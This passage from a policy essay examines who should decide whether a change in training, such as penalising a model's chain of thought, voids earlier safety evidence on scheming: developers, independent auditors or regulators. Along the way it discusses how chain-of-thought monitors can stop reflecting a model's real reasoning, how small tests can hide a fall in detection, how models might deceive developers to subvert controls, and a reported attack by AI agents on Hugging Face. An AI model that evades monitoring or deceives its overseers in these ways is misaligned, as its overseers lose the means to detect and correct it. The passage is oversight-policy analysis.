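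Much of what this approach needs already exists. Anthropic has a designated officer who rules on how to interpret its policy, a channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance, and a commitment to disclose when it has redacted something. OpenAI's record of when a justification might lapse could supply the criteria. But none of the three companies' triggers requires the company to announce when it decides that no new assessment is needed. A company could therefore wrongly treat a change as "incremental" without making any statement that others could dispute. Anthropic's duty to justify its groupings comes closest to filling this gap.

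Liability also needs specific criteria. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises that framework's sections on safeguards for not specifying the required level of assurance, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". An officer could certify compliance with such a vague rule at little risk, because hardly any conduct would violate it.

### The developer as judge in its own case

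The main objection to self-declaration is that the party with the most to gain makes the decision. Publishing reasons does not remove this conflict of interest, which can influence the subjective judgements involved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of that difficulty, the company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

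Defenders can reply that developers do make decisions against their own interest. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the company finds that a model has "Critical" capability, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, yet OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise. The same approach would suit training changes. The developer would reset the safety evidence unless it could show that the old evidence still applied.

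These examples are evidence of restraint, but they concern capabilities. Outsiders can test a model's hacking skills after its release, so a company that understated them would risk embarrassment. A training penalty on the chain of thought is harder for outsiders to detect. Companies also announce their cautious decisions, while the public rarely hears about close calls in which they chose the more convenient option. Google's later dispute over its Deep Think model shows that outsiders and the developer can disagree even about a visible update.

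Anthropic's record of admitting mistakes supports letting the developer decide, up to a point. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. It could have kept quiet about these lapses, although they were small. One of its remedies was to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which it said would help avoid rushed work.

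Internal checks do not depend on outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must share each approved risk report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must also approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Employees who see the unredacted report can object. These people may know enough to spot a false label, but many of them work for the company or own part of it. The outside review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

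Karnofsky's remedy of making an honest answer less burdensome for the developer also works without outside checking. But a paradigm-change trigger is useful because it makes the developer stop relying on old evidence, which is a large part of the burden. If the company softens that requirement enough to remove the temptation to answer dishonestly, the rule may no longer require much.

The replies based on liability and reputation depend on outsiders being able to check. A penalty for false statements has no effect if nobody can obtain the training logs, and customers cannot punish a misleading label if they cannot tell that it is misleading. A good track record is also weak evidence if outsiders can examine only the decisions the company chose to publish. Letting an outsider inspect the logs confidentially would strengthen all of these replies, but that outsider would then have much of the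 knowledge that was supposed to make the developer the only competent decider.

Anthropic does not defend self-declaration as a permanent arrangement. In April 2026 it wrote that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case was adequate. It suggested that auditors and other independent bodies could review the arguments under voluntary agreements until governments set up such a system.

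## The case for independent auditors

An independent auditor could know much of what the developer knows without sharing its reasons to prefer one label over another. An auditor on a fixed fee bears none of the developer's costs in the payoff model and gains nothing when the developer gets out of an old commitment.

Confidentiality agreements can ease much of the worry about trade secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under agreed terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which outsiders see confidential material and publish their conclusions.

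An auditor could also make judgements comparable across companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have different triggers for a new assessment, but a shared auditor could apply the same test to all three. Developers might also be more willing to report changes honestly, because a developer loses fewer customers to a delay if its competitors face the same delay for the same change.

### Proposals for outside deciders

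Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit that campaigns for external audits of the most capable models. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

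*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and dozens of co-authors, sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and depend less on the company's word. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor today could therefore make a false label riskier for the developer but could not rule one out.

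Two of their recommendations come close to a paradigm-change trigger. They want major changes, such as new releases, to prompt a review, and they want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, which would lapse automatically if an important one failed. A finding that a model is unlikely to scheme might assume that no stage of training rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. If a later stage did so, the finding would lapse, whatever the developer called the change. Some of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models and would get more work from wider auditing, which is a reason to check their optimism about it.

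The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". In Gallagher's summary, the government defines the outcomes it wants, and private bodies that it licenses and oversees compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. A government might require that safety evidence apply to the model in use, and leave the licensed bodies to work out how to test this. Competition might produce better tests, but it would do harm if developers could choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to check results as well as issue licences.

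In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

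### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic announced its first embedded team of outside evaluators in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

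METR does not normally have access to details of a model's architecture. This is a serious gap for classifying training changes, because switching to reasoning in internal states would probably involve changing the architecture. METR might notice that the model wrote less before answering, but it would lack the documents that explain why. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

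That fear gives developers more reason to hide their designs from an auditor who works for several of them, although such an auditor could compare their training changes. METR's embedded team also works separately from METR's other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. Auditors would therefore have to rely mostly on written criteria and published decisions to make their judgements comparable.

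OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work is the most relevant to scheming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

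OpenAI's terms for Apollo are narrower than Anthropic's for METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee without OpenAI's approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knew about an undisclosed penalty on the chain of thought might not come forward under those terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

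OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. At both companies, the reported terms let outsiders inspect and report but do not make their classifications final.

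### What the new audit rules require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year. It bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result.

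The auditor gets all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This audit would cover classification only indirectly. The developer's safety framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the definition is good. If the framework counted only a new foundational training run as a substantial modification, a developer could start penalising the chain of thought and still pass the audit. If the auditor did find a breach, it would be a failure to publish a required report. The audit provisions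 do not require a developer to stop relying on old evidence.

An annual audit might also come months after the release it covers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is about a tenth of the $31 million cost of the delay in the earlier example.

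California had no equivalent audit requirement when Illinois passed its law, according to Latham & Watkins. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, much as in a regulatory market. AB 1405, another bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. A certifying body could fairly easily take on classifying training changes, whereas a register would determine who may audit but not what they must ask.

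President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Under a clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work with an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This assessment could miss the effect of a new training method, because a chain-of-thought monitor could operate as intended on a model whose written reasoning no longer reflected its decisions. The accord also leaves the companies to develop standards together and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, names no common auditor or testing method.

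### How a classification audit could work

Suppose a developer cleared Model A for release in March, partly because a monitor could read its chain of thought. By September, the developer has built Model B from the same foundational training run, but has added a small reward for tidy reasoning during reinforcement learning. The developer calls the change incremental.

The auditor should ask which claims about Model B the old evidence still supports, since a small reward for tidiness would probably not count as a new paradigm. To answer that question, the auditor would need:

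- the safety case for Model A, including the assumptions behind each claim;
- the reward code and settings for every stage of training, with logs showing what actually ran;
- the history of checkpoints between the two models;
- a description of both architectures;
- the full monitoring results, including any runs the developer left out of its report.

The auditor should also choose which engineers to interview, since logs can be incomplete.

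Each new model should be compared with the last model cleared on fresh evidence, even if the developer has released others since. Otherwise a series of small changes could escape review. If a monitor's detection rate fell by two percentage points with each release, it would be ten points lower after five releases.

| Assumption behind the old evidence | Model A | Model B | Does the evidence carry over? |
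|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward or penalise the chain of thought | True | False, because of the tidiness reward | No |
| The model must write out long reasoning | True | True, with the same architecture | Yes |
| The monitor detects planted misbehaviour | 190 of 200 cases | 176 of 200 cases | Only in part |
| The model lacks the stealth to evade oversight | Failed the stealth tests | Not yet tested | Only if it fails new tests |

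The invented detection rates are 95% and 88%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.88 × 0.12/200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The seven-point fall is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 cases per model, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, and the same fall could easily be noise. A developer could therefore hide a real decline by running a small test, which is one reason to let the auditor set the sample size. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics instead of just validating the company's.

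In this example, the auditor would find that a partial reset was needed. The developer would repeat the stealth tests and set aside the monitoring evidence until that evidence had been re-established. The auditor could also estimate the probability that the old evidence as a whole no longer applied. With the earlier figures, any probability from 30% to 50% would put the risk of scheming above the 3% limit, so the auditor could decide without a more exact estimate.

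The developer should then be able to appeal. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. If the developer shows that the tidiness reward applied only to final answers, the auditor should change the finding. If the developer argues that the reward was too small to matter, a second panel of experts could decide. The reset should stand during the appeal so that the developer can't release the model in the meantime. But the panel would need a short deadline, because a mistaken reset could cost the developer millions of dollars a week.

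### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid a fixed fee still has a financial reason to avoid unfavourable findings if the developer decides whom to hire next year. Suppose an audit contract is worth $2 million a year, the auditor expects to keep it for five years, and an unfavourable finding raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. The finding would then cost the auditor $3 million in expected fees, even under a ban like Illinois's on tying payment to results.

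Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, including standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A public body could charge developers a levy and assign auditors itself, which would remove most of the $3 million incentive.

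Personal ties also affect an auditor's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but readers of an audit cannot correct for the effect of a friendship. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but such a rule does not cover friendships.

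### Hollow standards

An honest auditor can still approve a bad classification if the standard is weak. For example, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's law. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The Illinois audit has the same weakness when developers write their own definition of a substantial modification.

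She proposes separating the people who write the standard from the companies that must meet it. In US financial auditing, a nonprofit board of experts writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. An equivalent body for AI could revise its definitions faster than a legislature could. It could start with a list of training changes instead of a definition of "paradigm", match each change to the evidence a developer must re-establish, and expand the list as auditors found cases it had missed.

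### Too few auditors

Few people understand frontier training well enough to audit it, and many of them have worked for the developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, urges the state to strengthen its ecosystem for evaluating AI. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the volume of internal documents to take up most of their time. An earlier investigation supports him. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at the company. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated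 much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing important details.

A classification audit is a smaller job, because six people could probably compare the reward code and training logs of two models, and developers change their training methods less often than they release models. But this assumes the developer hands over the right records. Finding an undisclosed change would require searching much of the company's training work, and Krell's objection would then apply in full. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pool their expertise through consortia and subcontracting, which would help with specialist questions but would not quickly increase the number of auditors.

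### Access that a developer can withdraw

Anthropic gave METR its authority voluntarily, and Gyges objects that the company can revoke it at will. A developer has the strongest reason to end such an arrangement when it faces an expensive reset, which is also when an audit matters most. The right to publish offers some protection. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so a sudden loss of access would probably become known. Customers and investors could draw their own conclusions, but the auditor would still lack the records needed to classify the change.

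Some supporters of embedded evaluation want the law to guarantee access. Leicht's *Send Them In* argues that the US government should empower outside evaluators and secure their access to developers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes both auditing and embedded evaluators in its outline for federal legislation. From 2028, the Illinois law will give auditors a legal right to the records they need, but only for an annual compliance check. To make an auditor's classification final, a legislature would have to extend that right to each important training change and give a public authority the power to enforce the result.

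## The case for regulators

An auditor can find that a developer has mislabelled a training change, but only a public authority can compel the developer to act on the finding. A regulator could order the developer to hand over its training logs, block a release until there is new safety evidence, and apply the same definition to every company. No existing regime routinely gives a public body the final say on whether a training change is big enough to reset safety evidence, so the case for a regulator rests partly on how authorities have used related powers.

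### Powers that auditors lack

A prosecutor, unlike an embedded evaluator, can demand records the developer would prefer to withhold. In autumn 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

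A subpoena does not guarantee useful answers. The state later complained that OpenAI had replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the complaint. A regulator classifying training changes would do better with a law that names the records it needs, such as reward code and training logs. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from published documents, but it has no such rule for training logs.

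A regulator could also impose penalties that grow with the developer's revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the earlier example, with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion. A false label that saves $56 million stops being profitable once the chance of that fine exceeds about 5%. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed about 47%, so deterrence depends heavily on how large a fine the developer expects.

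A public standard would also protect honest developers more fully than a shared auditor could, because it would bind even companies that would never have hired a strict auditor. In November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during training would let an outsider examine a new method before the developer had a finished model to sell.

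The public also has a claim to a part in the decision. In the earlier example, the label determines whether the developer reports a 1.1% or a 10% risk of scheming. The developer's owners get most of the benefit from the lower figure, while people who never agreed to the risk could suffer the harm. A regulator can be required to publish its reasons and defend them in court, and a legislature can replace a bad rule.

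### Approval before release and enforcement afterwards

A public authority could rule on a training change before or after the model is released. Under an approval system, the developer cannot release the model until the authority has accepted the developer's classification of the change. Under an enforcement system, the developer classifies the change and releases the model, and the authority may investigate later.

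Approval catches a false label before anyone relies on it, but it can delay every release. In the earlier example, a week's delay costs the developer about $7.7 million. If the developer released ten models a year and approval delayed each by two weeks, the total would be about $154 million, even if only one model used a new training method. Enforcement avoids needless delays, but a scheming model might already have done harm by the time an investigator checked the logs.

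None of the four main regimes in the EU and the United States requires general approval before a developer releases a frontier model.

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider still classifies each change first. The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, but not for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the life cycle that began with its main pretraining run. A provider could therefore add a new kind of reinforcement learning without the result counting as a new model, although it would still have to keep assessing the risks of a high-risk model. The AI Office has not had these powers long enough for anyone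 to know how it would handle a disputed classification.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but no official has to approve the report. The law's text in AGORA defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not define "substantially modified". From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to three of the law's definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise those definitions by regulation, but Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final law leaves any change to the Legislature.

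The law also has a gap for models used only internally. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company could use a model trained by a new method for its own research without publishing a transparency report. A large developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

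One provision could cover scheming regardless of how the training change is labelled. It requires a developer to report within 15 days of discovering that a model has deceived it to subvert its controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The provision helps once someone has detected the deception, whereas a paradigm-change trigger is meant to work before then.

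New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes an arrangement similar to California's, in which the developer's framework explains when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require disclosures. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. That office might be able to narrow the developer's discretion without a new statute. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

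**US federal government.** An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Of the four regimes, only this one is built around testing before release, but developers can decline to take part.

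| Regime | When the authority acts | Who first decides that a model is new | Is "substantially modified" defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Mainly after release | The provider, guided by the Commission | For AI systems, but not for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | After release, through the attorney general | The developer | No; the developer's framework supplies the test |
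| New York's RAISE Act | After release, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer's framework supplies the test, though the new office can make rules |
| US voluntary testing | Before release, if the developer takes part | The developer, by choosing what to submit | Unknown, because the framework is confidential |

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading model off the market within a day. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safety rules, in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from Fable 5 and a more tightly controlled model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (The Hacker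 News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*).

The government lifted the restriction 18 days later. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed an export licence for the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Lutnick attached conditions, which Anthropic accepted.

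Few fines could put as much financial pressure on a developer as such an order. If the developer with $40 billion in revenue earned a tenth of it from the withdrawn model, 18 days offline would cost about $197 million, nearly 200 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The order also shows that a government does not need to find every problem itself, since researchers at another company discovered this one.

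But the Commerce Department's order was poorly targeted. The department had export controls available, so it wrote an order based on nationality to address a problem with the model's safeguards, and American users lost access too. A regulator enforcing a reset could act more precisely. For example, if a new training method had made the model's chain of thought unreliable, the regulator could suspend only the uses for which the developer relied on chain-of-thought monitoring.

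The episode is weak evidence that the government would classify training changes well, since outsiders can demonstrate a jailbreak far more easily than a training penalty on the chain of thought. The public also learned little about the reasoning behind the decision. The Next Web found the political background unclear, including the roles of competitive pressure and an alleged link to China. *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026), a column, called US AI policy "still a mess" in its headline.

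The government also treated competitors differently. DW reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners but gave Anthropic a binding order. The models may have posed different risks, but without published criteria, a competitor cannot tell whether the government applied the same standard to both.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

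OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the category closest to scheming.

SB 53 gives the allegation some support. A large developer must follow its published framework, and its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under that framework and their results. Assigning the tiers privately would therefore probably not be enough. But the missing tiers do not settle the legal question, which also depends on the framework's wording and any overlap between the two sets of assessments.

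The dispute also shows how a developer could defend leaving out an assessment, by arguing that its latest release was neither new nor substantially modified. OpenAI did not make this argument in its reported response. It would be hard to make for a model marketed as GPT-6, but easier for a less prominent update.

A watchdog could spot the missing tiers by reading OpenAI's published documents, but the state might still not respond publicly. After an earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can bring a civil action for these violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

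California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta alleged the company had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and mentions neither SB 53 nor the risk tiers. As reported, then, the suit does not resolve the Midas Project's allegation.

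The state may have found broader laws more useful. It is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation by each of the two named defendants in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The changes to OpenAI's conduct could matter far more, since a judge could require safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

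### "Trust but verify"

A public authority could supervise how training changes are classified without making the first decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called this approach "trust but verify", and *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, expands it into a guide to implementing SB 53. Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check their claims.

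The Carnegie report presents required disclosure as an answer to an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose evidence now gives lawmakers better information for later rules. If a paradigm-change trigger followed this approach, the developer would propose a classification for its training change and disclose its reasons, and a public body would check those reasons and overturn a bad classification.

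SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group adds that the law sets no minimum standard for a framework, so state checks could have the same weakness as the Illinois audit.

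The Carnegie report says California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government under SB 53, and it calls the level of detail required in safety frameworks an important early choice. A more detailed framework would give the state specific facts to check when a training change is classified.

This middle position suits routine updates better than paradigm changes. When a developer adjusts a known method, the state can probably check a sample of classifications after release. But people may already be relying on the model by then, which is a greater concern if the developer has made it reason in internal states. A regulator could require approval for a short list of such changes and leave the rest to later enforcement.

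### Expertise and speed

Governments employ few people who could read a frontier developer's training code and judge how it affects evidence about scheming. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which lists severe-risk evaluations and audits as obligations although they depend on "unstated prerequisites". Similarly, a law requiring an agency to classify training changes would achieve little until the agency had staff, access and a method.

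A regulator can use outside experts, though, and still make the legal decision itself. The AI Office may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. California could use the independent verification organisations created by SB 813. Newsom has since signed that bill and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. New York will charge large developers to cover its office's costs, which could help it pay for specialists. Experts also move into government. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

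The objection that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track is strongest against definitions written into statute. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this objection in arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point. But an agency with rulemaking power could update a list of training methods as the methods changed, or decide individual cases without one.

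The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 took effect at once, while California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The difference probably reflects the kind of power involved, since a prosecutor must build a case that will survive in court. A regulator could avoid much of the delay by reviewing a planned change during training. A 30-day review would add little delay if training took several months, but the regulator would have to review the change again if the developer altered the method during that time.

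### Political pressure and capture

A regulator does not share the developer's profits, but its political superiors may still want a quick release. President Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the June executive order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. His administration also wants the United States to outpace China in AI. An official who answers to the White House could face pressure to call a new training method incremental, much as a developer's staff might.

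Politics can also lead officials to enforce too aggressively. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general separately asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it had third-party oversight. If each state set its own conditions, developers could face several standards.

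Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit both kinds of pressure. California must prove its allegations before a judge, and OpenAI can contest them. Anthropic, by contrast, spent much of June meeting officials in Washington, and the public saw little of what persuaded those officials. The confidential testing framework has the same defect, because the government could accept a false label and outsiders might never learn that it had reviewed the model.

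A slower danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can begin while legislators are still writing the rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says SB 53 was weakened after the technology industry lobbied. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, names OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies that lobbied against SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

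OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious security incidents during training and evaluation. The request may be a sincere response to the Hugging Face attack, and the monitoring would add a real safeguard. But the reported proposals concern containment and cybersecurity, and they would still let developers define "substantially modified" for themselves.

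A regulator still has some protection that an auditor lacks. A developer can replace an auditor when the contract ends, but it cannot choose a different attorney general or stop paying New York's compulsory charge because it dislikes a decision. It has to influence the regulator through lobbying, lawsuits and the prospect of jobs for officials. Waiting periods before officials can join a developer would reduce the influence of job prospects, and publishing the classifications would let outsiders see whether the regulator kept deciding in the industry's favour.

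## How developers have classified their own models since 2025

The paradigm-change trigger is still a proposal, so nobody can check how honestly developers would apply it. The nearest evidence comes from disputes over whether a company's existing safety rules covered a particular model. Each time, the company decided for itself, and critics objected that it had picked the convenient answer. These decisions date from March 2025 to February 2026, before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so companies may behave differently now.

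Several of the accounts come from the Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for. The group looks for weakened policies and broken promises, so its cases can't show how often developers classify their models correctly. The public accounts also cite no internal documents showing that staff knew a label was wrong. Either motivated judgement or plain error could therefore explain each case.

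### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a setting in Google's Gemini models that uses more computation on a question before answering. On 12 February 2026 Google released a "major upgrade" to it. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had put through its frontier safety tests in November 2025, had scored 31.1%. The announcement gives no safety results. A companion document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), explains how the company ran the benchmarks, but it has no section on severe risks and does not name the model that Deep Think ran on.

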